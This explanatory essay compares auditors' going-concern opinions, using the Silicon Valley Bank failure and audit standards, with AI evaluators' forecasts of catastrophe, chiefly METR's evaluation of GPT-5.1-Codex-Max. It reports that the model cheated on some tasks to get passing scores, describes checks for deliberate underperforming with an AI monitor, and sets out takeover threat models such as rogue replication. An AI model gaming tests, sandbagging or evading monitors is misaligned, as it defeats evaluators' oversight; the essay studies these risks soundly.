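# Should AI evaluators forecast catastrophic harm? The evidence from auditors' going-concern opinions

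## Two professions asked to judge the future

A going-concern opinion is a financial auditor's warning of serious doubt that a company will survive roughly the next year. Auditors of US public companies must consider at every annual audit whether to give one, so researchers can compare decades of auditors' decisions with what happened to the companies. AI evaluators, the organisations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety claims, are now asked to make a similar judgment about whether a model, or the developer's next models, will cause a catastrophe. They have no comparable record of their own, and the auditors' record is one place to look for lessons.

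A bank failure in 2023 shows what the public expects of auditors in this respect. On 24 February 2023 KPMG, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, signed its report on the accounts of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender whose customers included nearly half of the country's venture-backed technology and life-science companies. The report was clean and contained no going-concern warning. On 8 March the bank set out to raise emergency capital. According to *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, more than a fifth of all deposits, and queued requests for another $100 billion. State regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

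Weil and Eaglesham's *KPMG Gave SVB, Signature Bank Clean Bill of Health Weeks Before Collapse* (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Silicon Valley Bank had failed 14 days after its auditor passed it as healthy. According to the Subcommittee, many depositors and investors had also taken the audit to mean that the bank was sound. KPMG saw its job differently. Its US head, Paul Knopp, stood by the work in The Irish Times' *KPMG stands by audits of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* (2023) and blamed "market-driven events" in the days between the report and the collapse. Dan Goelzer, a former member of the US audit regulator, similarly said in Bloomberg Government's *KPMG’s Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025) that nobody should read an opinion on the accounts as a promise that the company is "stable and fine".

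KPMG had considered whether the bank would survive. The day before the firm signed, its lead partner approved a checklist of 64 events or conditions that might threaten the bank over the following 12 months. The audit team had answered "no" to every one. The Subcommittee staff thought that at least six applied. KPMG disputes five of them and concedes that its answer on the sixth, a fall of more than 20% in the share price, was a "documentation error". A "yes" would have required a written explanation of why the condition did not threaten the bank, but not necessarily a warning.

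The dispute about the bank's bonds matters more. The bank held $91.3 billion of securities that it had classed as "held to maturity", which allowed it to carry them in the accounts at roughly what it had paid. Interest rates had since risen, and the securities' market value had fallen to $76.2 billion. KPMG's lead partner told the staff that the $15.1 billion loss would reverse itself, because the securities were government-backed, were still paying interest, and would repay in full at the end of their term. That is correct as long as the bank never has to sell them. Whether it would have to sell depended on its depositors, and 94% of their money was not federally insured. Forecasting the bank's survival therefore required predicting whether depositors would panic, which the auditors could not read from the bank's accounts.

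A single bank failure, selected because the bank failed, cannot show that auditors forecast badly in general. KPMG points out that the bank's supervisors had rated it unlikely to fail, and the Senate staff took no position on whether the firm had broken any auditing standard. Kris Bennatti, who runs the investment research platform Hudson Labs, told Bloomberg Government that the staff had misunderstood what audit reports are for. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, was more critical of the auditors. In the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Auditors Didn’t Flag Risks Building Up in Banks*, he said they had missed a fire in the basement but "did point out the peeling paint on the flower box". The audit report had flagged possible losses on loans but left out the bonds.

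### What an audit covers

In an audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement due to error or fraud. This definition comes from the *Investor Bulletin* (2025) of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets US auditing standards and inspects the firms that follow them. The company's managers prepare the accounts and the auditor checks them, as the US securities regulator, the SEC, explains in its investor guide *All About Auditors* (2002). The company pays the auditor. KPMG charged Silicon Valley Bank $10.9 million for the 2022 audit, on which more than 250 of its people spent over 40,000 hours.

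At the end the auditor gives one of four opinions, which the PCAOB's *AS 3101* and the PCAOB's *AS 3105* define:

- unqualified (the "clean" report of the newspapers): the accounts present the company's finances fairly in all material respects;
- qualified: they do so except for a matter that the auditor describes;
- adverse: they do not present the company's finances fairly;
- disclaimer: the auditor expresses no opinion, for example because the company restricted the audit.

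Auditors who work under international rules have the same three departures from a clean report, set out in the IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*.

All four concern the accounts, and a company heading for bankruptcy can still report its losses and debts accurately. This is why a going-concern opinion is usually not an adverse opinion. An auditor who has substantial doubt about the company's survival (the US threshold; the international counterpart is "material uncertainty") adds a paragraph to the report, and under AS 3101 that paragraph does not change the opinion on the accounts. In the example given in the PCAOB's *AS 2415*, the standard for going-concern judgments, the auditor refers to a note in which the company itself describes recurring losses and a shortage of capital, and states that these raise substantial doubt. The auditor may have to give a qualified or adverse opinion only if the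 company has not disclosed its trouble adequately, because the accounts themselves are then misleading.

Under the same standard, an auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events", and readers should not take the absence of a warning as assurance. Yet the auditor must still evaluate whether there is substantial doubt about the company's ability to continue as a going concern for up to a year beyond the date of the accounts, which most people would call a prediction. The two rules are compatible if the auditor is responsible only for weighing the evidence that exists on the day of signing, and not for what happens afterwards, though Silicon Valley Bank's depositors do not seem to have read the report that way.

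### What an AI evaluation covers

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which an evaluator sets a model tasks or stages situations for it, records what it does and reports the results. Developers run many of these tests themselves. The best-known outside evaluators are METR, a research nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deception and other covert behaviour; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

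AI evaluators have a different relationship with the companies they examine than auditors do. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* appears alongside a list of fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with developers and the other three, all on Chinese models, with no company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. So a developer has no fee to withdraw, but it does control access that METR needs.

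An evaluation can produce three kinds of statement, which readers easily confuse. If a model completes 70 of 100 hacking exercises, "the model scored 70%" is a record of a past result, and another team with the same model and exercises can check it.

"The model can break into a company's network" is an inference from that record, and it can overstate or understate the model's ability. The exercises may be easier than real networks because nobody is defending against the attack, or the model may have seen the solutions in training. Better tools or instructions might also have drawn out more skill than the test did, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

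An evaluator needs to know much more to support the claim "The model is likely to cause a serious breach once the developer releases it", and much of that is not about the model. The likelihood depends on who gets access, how many of them mean harm, whether the developer's safeguards hold, how quickly defenders notice, and how long a period the claim covers. A model that carries out long tasks as an agent with little supervision might also do damage nobody asked for. METR now proposes to examine whether agents inside a developer could cause serious harm without being caught, which depends on the developer's monitoring as much as on the agents.

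A model can pass a test and still be likely to cause a disaster, because customers may use it far more often than evaluators test it. Suppose that a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 uses, at random and independently. An evaluator who runs 1,000 trials has about a 99% chance of seeing no disaster. If customers then use the model 100,000 times, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%. The evaluator's report of a clean test would be accurate, but a reader would be wrong to infer from it that a disaster was unlikely.

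Evaluators already go somewhat beyond test scores. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the leading AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge. The claim about ability is a statement of the second kind, and the claim about motive is a step towards the third, though the conclusion leaves open how likely serious harm is.

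People who speak of catastrophic harm also mean different things by it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave the examples of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework uses similar figures for what it calls "severe harm". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets a much lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Evaluators worry most about biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot readily stop them. Loss of control alone ranges from damage that people could contain with great difficulty to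 human extinction. Unlike a bankruptcy, which has a date and a court file, a catastrophe has no agreed definition, so a verdict that one is "unlikely" means little until the evaluator says which of these events it covers and by when.

### Where the comparison strains

Others have already used financial auditing as a model for AI. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, called it "an obvious referent" and listed suggestions from public comments, including an oversight board like the PCAOB and yearly assessments of internal controls over AI risk that auditors would attest to. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with deep access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. These proposals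 borrow the part of auditing that checks what a company has reported. Neither NTIA's list nor Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI auditing includes a counterpart to the going-concern opinion.

That leaves open whether evaluators should also issue forward-looking verdicts (published judgments of how likely a future harm is) and, if so, in what form. The auditors' experience can help answer this only to the extent that an AI catastrophe resembles a bankruptcy, and there are large differences between the two.

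Companies fail often. Twenty-five US banks failed in 2008 during the mortgage crisis, and banks are only a small and closely supervised part of the economy. No AI model is known to have caused thousands of deaths, so an evaluator has no usable base rate, which is the frequency of an event in the whole group before anyone judges a particular case. An evaluator who calls a catastrophe unlikely therefore has little to tell a reader who asks what it is being compared with.

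Much of the damage from a bankruptcy is also repairable. In the months after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the government sold most of the bank's assets to another bank, HSBC bought the British business, and depositors got their money back, although investors did not. Nobody can undo thousands of deaths, and a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies. When an auditor gives a false warning or misses a failure, people mainly lose money and jobs. An evaluator's false warning also costs money, but people die in a missed catastrophe, which is a reason to warn at a lower probability than an auditor would.

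Bankruptcy and catastrophic AI harm also differ in who gets hurt. Most people who lose money in a bankruptcy chose to deal with the company, by buying its shares, lending to it, working for it or selling it supplies. The losses can spread well beyond them. The three large US bank failures of early 2023 wiped out $54 billion in stocks and bonds, according to figures the Subcommittee collected, and $108 billion of deposits left smaller banks within days of the first failure. Still, an investor who reads a going-concern warning can sell, and a depositor can withdraw. People who fall ill in a pandemic that a model helped someone start may never have heard of the developer, and they have no investment or deposit to take out. A published verdict protects them only if a government or the developer acts on it.

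The most important difference for judging a forecaster's skill is the availability of past data. Researchers can match going-concern decisions with later bankruptcy filings, and the accounts behind those decisions come in a standard format that changes slowly. AI models change quickly, and nearly every METR report covers a new one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer alters the model or the software around it.

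Evaluators do have a growing stock of smaller incidents. In September 2026 Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the US Senate written testimony about one that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about industry-wide patterns in the risks from AI agents. Evaluators can learn from such incidents how harm begins, but they can learn much less about how often it would become catastrophic.

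## How an auditor reaches a going-concern opinion

Auditors of US public companies follow AS 2415 when deciding whether to give a going-concern opinion. The accountants' professional body wrote this standard in the 1980s, and the PCAOB later took it over. Auditors look for conditions that threaten the company, examine its managers' plans for dealing with them, and then conclude whether substantial doubt remains about the company's survival. Auditors in many other countries follow similar steps under ISA 570, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB has revised it for accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, and the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025) contains the new text. A separate US accounting rule, ASU 2014-15, requires a company's managers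 to assess whether it will survive.

### From signs of distress to a conclusion

Under AS 2415, the ordinary work of an audit should reveal signs that a company is in trouble, so the auditor does not have to run separate tests to look for them. The auditor already reads the minutes of board meetings, checks that the company has kept to its loan agreements and asks its lawyers about lawsuits. Typical signs are repeated losses, more cash going out than coming in, a missed loan payment, suppliers who refuse the usual credit, or the loss of a main customer. Another is the breach of a loan covenant, which is a condition of the loan, such as keeping a minimum level of cash. A breach can entitle the lender to demand early repayment. Some of these signs mean little alone, so the auditor considers them together.

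The list in ISA 570 is longer than the US list. It includes loans that will soon fall due with no realistic prospect of renewal, heavy exposure to interest rates, and a mismatch between when assets pay out and when debts fall due. Silicon Valley Bank had the last two problems. Sandra Peters of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, criticised the US list in Ho's *Auditing and Accounting Boards Should Work Together*, a September 2023 news report. She said that most of its items concern the company's internal affairs and that it does not necessarily cover market conditions.

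Management's own assessment comes next. International accounting rules have long required one, but US rules did not until the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes them, issued ASU 2014-15 in August 2014. Mosco and Crowley's *Heads Up — FASB issues ASU on going concern* explains that auditors previously had to use their own auditing standard to judge what a company should disclose, and that practice varied. Managers must now make the assessment for every annual and interim report, using what they know or could find out without undue cost and effort.

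The auditor then tests the assessment. Under the revised ISA 570, this means checking the method, the main assumptions and the data, for example by comparing last year's forecast with what happened. The auditor also looks for signs of bias, such as a forecasting method that managers changed without a clear reason. If managers refuse to make an assessment, the auditor may lack the evidence to give any opinion on the accounts.

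Most companies in trouble have a rescue plan, such as selling assets, borrowing, cutting spending or raising money from shareholders. Much of the auditor's judgment goes into deciding whether the plan is credible. Under ISA 570, the auditor asks whether the plan would be enough, whether it is feasible, and whether managers intend to carry it out and are able to. If the plan relies on money from someone else, the auditor needs evidence that the provider is willing and able to pay. Banks are often reluctant to confirm in writing that they will renew a loan. The auditor can ask the bank why and ask management what else it could do. If there is no alternative, a material uncertainty may exist.

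AS 2415 directs the auditor to consider "existing or committed" credit and whether anyone would buy the assets that managers plan to sell. Under ASU 2014-15, managers may count a plan only if they approved it before issuing the accounts and it is probable both that they will carry it out within the year and that it will then solve the problem.

### Which conclusion leads to which report

The table sets out how the auditor's conclusion about survival combines with the opinion on the accounts.

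| What the auditor concludes | US report under AS 2415 | International report under ISA 570 (Revised 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| No serious doubt | Clean opinion; the report need not mention going concern | Clean opinion, with a "Going Concern" section stating that the auditor identified no material uncertainty |
| Serious signs of distress, but the rescue plan should work | Clean opinion with no warning; the auditor considers whether the notes to the accounts should describe the problem | The same "Going Concern" section; for a listed company, it also describes how the auditor tested management's assessment if that took significant judgment |
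| Doubt remains, and the accounts disclose it properly | Clean opinion plus a paragraph stating substantial doubt | Clean opinion plus a section headed "Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern" |
| Doubt remains, and the accounts do not disclose it properly | Possibly a qualified or adverse opinion | Qualified or adverse opinion, plus the "Material Uncertainty" section |
| The company has no realistic alternative to closing, but its accounts assume that it will continue | No specific rule in the standard | Adverse opinion |
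| The uncertainties or gaps in the evidence are too great for any opinion | The auditor may disclaim an opinion and must give the reasons | Disclaimer, normally without a separate going-concern section |

The third row is the usual going-concern opinion. In the US, the paragraph that states the doubt must contain the terms "substantial doubt" and "going concern", and AS 2415 forbids conditional language. For example, an auditor may not write "there is substantial doubt unless the company finds new money". The auditor must first decide whether the money is likely to arrive, and then either state the doubt or leave it out.

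When a US filing contains a going-concern warning, the company must also prominently disclose its difficulties and discuss a viable plan to remove the threat, according to PwC's *4230.1 Going Concern Modifications*. The plan should keep the company going for at least 12 months after the date of the accounts.

### One year from when?

These rules all use a period of about a year, but the period starts on different dates. AS 2415 limits it to one year after the date of the accounts, so an auditor who signs three months after that date looks only nine months ahead. ASU 2014-15 requires managers to assess the full year after the day they issue the accounts. The earlier ISA 570 used the period in the accounting rules, normally at least 12 months from the end of the financial year. The revised ISA 570 starts the period on the day the company approves the accounts.

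In one experiment, the wording of the period auditors must consider affected their decisions. Daugherty, Dee and colleagues (2016), in *The terminology of going concern standards*, gave 84 practising auditors, most of them partners or senior managers at international firms, the same facts about a made-up company. They then asked how likely each auditor was to issue a warning under four descriptions of the period. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), the average was 3.40 when the period could not exceed one year and 4.03 when it was "the foreseeable future", a modest difference. The auditors also wanted different evidence. With the one-year limit, 66% chose a one-year projected balance sheet as one of the three most important items. With no limit, only 23% did, and more chose three-year projections of sales and cash.

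Auditors who follow international standards must ask managers whether they know of threats beyond the assessment period, but the auditors do not have to search for such threats themselves. If one comes to light, the auditor must ask management to consider how it affects the assessment. Ho reported that Dane Mott, an accounting analyst at the investment firm Capital Group, told a PCAOB advisory group in 2023 that the 12-month limit in the US accounting rule should be removed. Mott pointed out that companies already publish the payments they owe several years ahead, and that trouble in the third year is relevant to an investor today.

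The longer period is one of several changes in the revised ISA 570. The IAASB (2025) presented them as a response to corporate failures that had raised questions about what auditors are responsible for. The other main changes are:

- Auditors must evaluate management's assessment at every company, including those that show no signs of trouble.
- Nearly every audit report will have a section on going concern. Until now, a reader usually had to infer from silence that the auditor had found no material uncertainty.
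- In reports on listed companies, auditors must describe how they evaluated management's assessment if there is a material uncertainty, or if ruling one out took significant judgment by management.
- An auditor who is considering a warning must check whether the law or the profession's ethical rules require or permit a report to an outside authority, such as a banking supervisor.

A company with a calendar financial year will first receive the new report on its 2027 accounts, which it will publish in 2028. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council has published the final version of its own revised going-concern standard, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026).

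This change does not apply to audits of US public companies. The PCAOB had worked on and off for about a decade on revising AS 2415 when Ho reported in September 2023 that a proposal was due within months. The PCAOB has still not issued one. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, which includes events up to November 2026, lists going concern as a current project, but the staff are still "evaluating feedback" and drawing up a project plan. They are considering targeted amendments to align the auditor's duties better with management's, and possibly to bring the standard closer to the revised ISA 570. The board that sets standards for audits of private US companies is considering the same question and might publish a draft by the end of 2026, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

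### How much doubt is "substantial"?

Neither auditing standard gives a numerical threshold. ISA 570 defines a material uncertainty by the likelihood of the threatening events and the size of their possible impact, and AS 2415 does not define substantial doubt. Under ASU 2014-15, substantial doubt exists when it is "probable" that the company will be unable to pay its debts as they fall due during the year. WilmerHale's *FASB Issues New Going Concern Standard* explains that the FASB took "probable" from an older rule on uncertain losses, such as those from lawsuits, where it means "likely to occur".

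Accounting firms have used different figures for "probable". According to Daugherty and colleagues, one of the largest firms suggested in a webcast on the new rule that it meant 80%, and another suggested 60% to 70% in its own webcast. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told the PCAOB's advisers that one Big Four firm used 75% in its internal manual. In explaining the rule, the FASB acknowledged that some people considered "probable" a higher bar than the substantial doubt auditors had been using. Mosco and Crowley report that it cited an academic study that put substantial doubt at 50% to 70%, and letters that put "probable" above 70%.

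Daugherty and colleagues also asked their auditors directly how likely failure had to be for each phrase to apply. Sixty-seven of them gave a figure for both "substantial doubt", the US wording, and "significant doubt", the international wording. On average, they required a 67% chance of failure for substantial doubt and 60% for significant doubt. Their answers varied widely. For substantial doubt, 70% of the auditors set the threshold at 75% or lower, and the other 30% set it higher.

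Readers of audit reports attach different probabilities to "substantial doubt" than auditors do. In *What is "Substantial Doubt"?*, Ponemon and Raghunandan (1994) asked auditors, bank loan officers, financial analysts, judges in commercial cases and the staff of a US congressman what probability the phrase meant. The bankers and analysts gave higher figures than the auditors, and the judges and legislative staff gave lower ones. A banker may therefore think a company with a warning is closer to failure than its auditor meant, while a judge may think an auditor who gave no warning should have given one much earlier. An AI evaluator who reported a "substantial risk" of catastrophe without a figure could expect the same kind of disagreement.

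The thresholds auditors report may differ from the ones they apply. *Threshold adjustment in response to asymmetric loss functions* (2002) describes two studies in which experienced auditors estimated the chance that a company would fail and then decided whether to disclose the danger. The researchers used two cases based on real companies, one weaker than the other, and inferred from the auditors' decisions how likely failure had to be before they would disclose it. This threshold was lower for the weaker company, but when some of the auditors in the second study stated their threshold, the stated figure did not show the same drop. The researchers' explanation is that the possible errors have unequal consequences, so auditors become more willing to warn when a bad outcome looks more likely. If that is right, surveys such as the one by Daugherty and colleagues may overstate how certain auditors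 need to be before they warn about a very weak company.

Because the accounting rule and the auditing standard differ, an auditor can have substantial doubt while the company's managers, who apply "probable", see nothing to disclose. PCAOB staff found this mismatch in 13% of the cases they examined from companies' 2016 accounts, according to Ho. Some people had expected auditors to adopt the stricter "probable" test themselves and give fewer warnings. Soon after ASU 2014-15 came out, PCAOB staff told auditors to keep following the existing audit standard, the Journal of Accountancy reported. Bakarich and Baranek (2020), in *Evidence on going concern reporting before and after ASU 2014–15*, found that after the update auditors became significantly more likely to warn about companies that went on to file for bankruptcy.

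Auditors and investors still disagree about the threshold. Representatives of audit firms told the PCAOB's advisory group in 2023 that auditors should use the FASB's definition. Turner thought that a warning based on any single threshold comes too late, and cited a CFA Institute survey in which investors asked for disclosures that grow stronger as a company's condition gets worse. Ho reported Turner as saying that investors want to know when a company first heads toward failure and whether it is getting closer.

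### One company, two due dates

Harrow Pumps, an invented manufacturer, ends its financial year on 31 December 2027 with $12 million in cash. It loses $0.5 million in cash every month, including interest, and must repay a $10 million bank loan at the end of October 2028. A second bank has offered a three-year loan of $10 million to replace it, but nobody has signed the offer. The company approves and issues its accounts on 31 March 2028, and the auditor signs the report on the same day.

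The auditor can easily see the signs of distress, since the company is losing money and a large debt will soon fall due. By the end of October the company will have lost another $5 million, leaving $7 million to repay the $10 million debt. Management's forecast shows no shortfall because management assumes that the second bank will lend.

The auditor therefore has to test that assumption. The offer depends on approval by the second bank's credit committee, and the bank will not confirm in writing that it will lend. The company has $10.5 million at the end of March, so to save the money instead, it could afford to lose only $0.5 million over the next seven months. It would have to cut its monthly loss from $500,000 to about $71,000 almost immediately. Management has no plan for that, and the company has no assets that it could sell in time.

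The auditor would probably conclude that substantial doubt remains, since the company cannot repay the loan without money that no lender has committed. If the notes to the accounts explain the problem properly, Harrow Pumps gets a clean opinion and a going-concern warning. An auditor applying international standards would probably reach the same result and report a material uncertainty. If the second bank had signed before 31 March, then one year after the auditor signed, the company would still have $4.5 million and no large debt due, and neither auditor would need to give a warning. If the bank signs in May, the company might ask its US auditor to reissue the report without the warning. The PCAOB's *AI 15* covers such requests.

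Now suppose that the auditor puts the chance of the second bank signing at 70%. The company then has about a 30% chance of defaulting, far below the 67% that auditors on average gave for substantial doubt. But the result under ASU 2014-15 depends instead on whether the new loan is "probable", because management may count the loan only if it is, and default is almost certain without it. Someone who takes "probable" to mean 80% would leave the loan out and disclose substantial doubt, while someone who takes it to mean 65% would count the loan and conclude that it removes the doubt. A disclosure of "substantial doubt" therefore does not necessarily mean that failure is more likely than survival.

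If the old loan instead falls due at the end of month fourteen, February 2029, the answer depends on which rule applies.

| Rule | Who makes the judgment | End of the period | Loan due October 2028 | Loan due February 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS 2415 | US auditor | 31 December 2028 | Inside | Outside |
| ASU 2014-15 | US management | 31 March 2029 | Inside | Inside |
| ISA 570 before the revision | International auditor | 31 December 2028 at the earliest | Inside | Outside the minimum period |
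| ISA 570 (Revised 2024) | International auditor | 31 March 2029 at the earliest | Inside | Inside |

At the end of December 2028 Harrow Pumps would still have $6 million and no payment due, so AS 2415 alone would not require a warning. But its managers must look as far as March 2029, so they would have to disclose substantial doubt unless the new loan was probable. The FASB knew of this mismatch and, as Mosco and Crowley note, expected that auditors would in practice mention the problem in their reports whenever management disclosed it. An auditor under the revised international standard would have to consider the February repayment and would probably report a material uncertainty.

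The later date does not make the company sounder. By February 2029 it would be $5 million short, compared with $3 million in October 2028, though it would have four more months to find a lender. A loan due in month sixteen would fall outside all four periods.

### Why the standards deny that this is a prediction

Auditors argued in the 1970s about whether to give these warnings, and the standards still describe the task cautiously. Under AS 2415, a company's failure within the year does not in itself show that the auditor did poor work. ISA 570 is worded more strongly, stating that the auditor "cannot predict such future events or conditions".

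The denial also gives auditors some legal protection. Daugherty and colleagues point out that investors and creditors may sue an auditor who missed a failure, and an auditor who had promised a forecast would be easier to sue. That does not make the denial wrong, since nobody could have known in March 2028 whether Harrow Pumps' second bank would sign in May.

Readers still have good reasons to treat the opinion as a forecast. Auditors readily express their threshold as a percentage chance of failure, and they have seen board minutes and lenders' letters that outside investors cannot. In a CFA Institute survey, 70% of the members who wanted investors to receive going-concern disclosures wanted them in the independent auditor's report, compared with 56% for the notes to the accounts.

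The new section in audit reports might widen the gap between what auditors do and what the public expects of them, although the IAASB hopes its revised standard will narrow it. A healthy company's report will now state that the auditor has "not identified a material uncertainty" about its survival, and the next paragraph will add that this is not a guarantee. Investors who used to take an auditor's silence as reassurance might find the explicit statement even more reassuring.

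## Forecasting risk from capability trends

AI evaluators have no equivalent of a company's accounts, but they can measure how capable a model is, estimate how quickly models are improving, and judge whether any model built within the forecast period will be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If they conclude that none will be, they can call the risk low without knowing whether a model would try to do harm.

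METR issued two verdicts of this kind in 2025, both on OpenAI models. The first, on GPT-5, appeared on 7 August and the second, on the programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on 19 November, according to METR's *Evaluation reports*. In August METR found that "further incremental development" of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to either of the two dangers it was considering. It counted an improvement as incremental if it was no larger than the step from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. That made the forecast partly circular, because it excluded any larger improvement. METR acknowledged the problem in November and forecast the next six months instead.

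### Measuring how long a task a model can do

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It had paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averaged the times of the successful attempts, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

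METR then ran the model on the same tasks and fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. One way to write the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h was 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 to 350 minutes), compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The new model reached 80% success only on tasks of about 30 minutes. Those two points on its curve give a b of about 0.8, which implies that the model would complete an eight-hour task roughly 29% of the time.

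The time horizon describes how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes the task several times faster than a person would. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

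The estimate also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had cheated in 14 of 385 runs on the longer tasks, getting a passing score without doing the work, and marked those runs as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the time horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR also found seven faulty tasks, and removing them alone gave 3 hours 28 minutes. Making both changes raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the published figure. METR considered even that "far from concerning", and noted that it had looked for faulty tasks only among the model's failures, which biases the correction upwards.

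### From the measurement to the verdict

METR then projected how capable OpenAI's models could become in six months. It used a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and repeats the calculation each time, to see how much the answer depends on the particular data. For each redraw, METR estimated the model's time horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, then projected the model's horizon six months ahead at that rate.

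METR also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally for 60 days before the release, which would start the projected growth 60 days earlier. For each future date, METR then took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the redraws exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

A simpler calculation shows how cautious that figure was. If a horizon h doubles every D days, it reaches h × 2^(d/D) after d days. There are 162 days from 19 November to the end of April, or 222 with the head start. METR's earlier research had found a doubling time of about seven months over the long run and about four months more recently. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, the horizon would reach about five and a half hours at the slower rate and about nine and a half at the faster one. METR's projection is higher because it also allows for errors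 in the starting point and the growth rate.

METR then set a ceiling of 20 hours, because it believed that most reasonable versions of the projection would stay below that. It still had to argue that a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be dangerous. It considered two threat models, which are accounts of how a catastrophe could come about:

- **AI R&D automation.** AI makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, or in some other way sets off a very rapid growth in capabilities.
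- **Rogue replication.** AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people, and keep them when people try to shut the systems down.

METR treats both as precursors to an AI takeover and thinks that takeover is unlikely if models can do neither.

However quickly an AI works, it cannot speed up research more than tenfold if people must spend a tenth of their original working time checking its output. METR thought that detailed checking takes longer than that in at least some areas, so a tenfold gain would require agents that people could leave almost unsupervised. It did not expect a model with a 20-hour horizon to be that reliable, because such a model would probably reach 80% success only on tasks of about five hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was well short of a 20-hour horizon. METR gave it two projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours, a stargazing planner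 and a text adventure game, and it failed all five attempts at each.

METR considered rogue replication even less likely, because an agent would have to run complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR also believed that test results overstate what agents can do in practice. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made "catastrophic errors stocking a vending machine". In a METR study from early 2025, experienced open-source programmers gained little or nothing from AI tools, even on short tasks.

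METR concluded that agents OpenAI developed over the next six months would pose a "very low" risk of AI takeover if their capabilities stayed on trend. It did not give a probability. It also did not assess the model's alignment or the risk that people would misuse it, for example to make weapons. It left out sabotage by AI models inside OpenAI, which it had covered in August, because a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the company.

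### What METR took on trust

A model might hide its abilities in a test, or the developer might have tools that make it much more capable than it looks from outside. METR could not settle such questions with its own tests. For the GPT-5 evaluation it had introduced a checklist of questions for the developer, which METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described as one of its advances in method. In November it used the checklist again. OpenAI, which also had the right to approve the report's text, gave METR these assurances:

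- Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities in the model.
- OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its reasoning traces, the written working that it produces before it answers.
- The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend that OpenAI expected from the growth in training compute.
- OpenAI had no particular reason to think that the reasoning traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume.
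- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- It had shared any techniques or internal tools that it knew would drastically improve performance.
- It was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work.
- It did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind METR's 20-hour ceiling. METR had chosen the 60-day head start before receiving it, and said afterwards the information supported the ceiling.

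METR assumed, without verifying, that OpenAI's assurances were true. An auditor whose client expects a bank loan can ask the bank to confirm it. Most of OpenAI's assurances have no such third party, so an evaluator could check them only by inspecting the company's records and systems.

METR looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming by examining 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, some with the help of an AI monitor. The monitor flagged seven runs, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. METR called its evidence weak, but thought that a model this unreliable was unlikely to mislead it without leaving traces.

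### How the capability forecast turned out

The six months ended in mid-May 2026. Under METR's usual rules, OpenAI's models stayed below the ceiling on the available measurements. By 20 February METR had added OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart. Both ranked below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR first estimated at about 14.5 hours. METR added GPT-5.4 in April but later listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no estimate.

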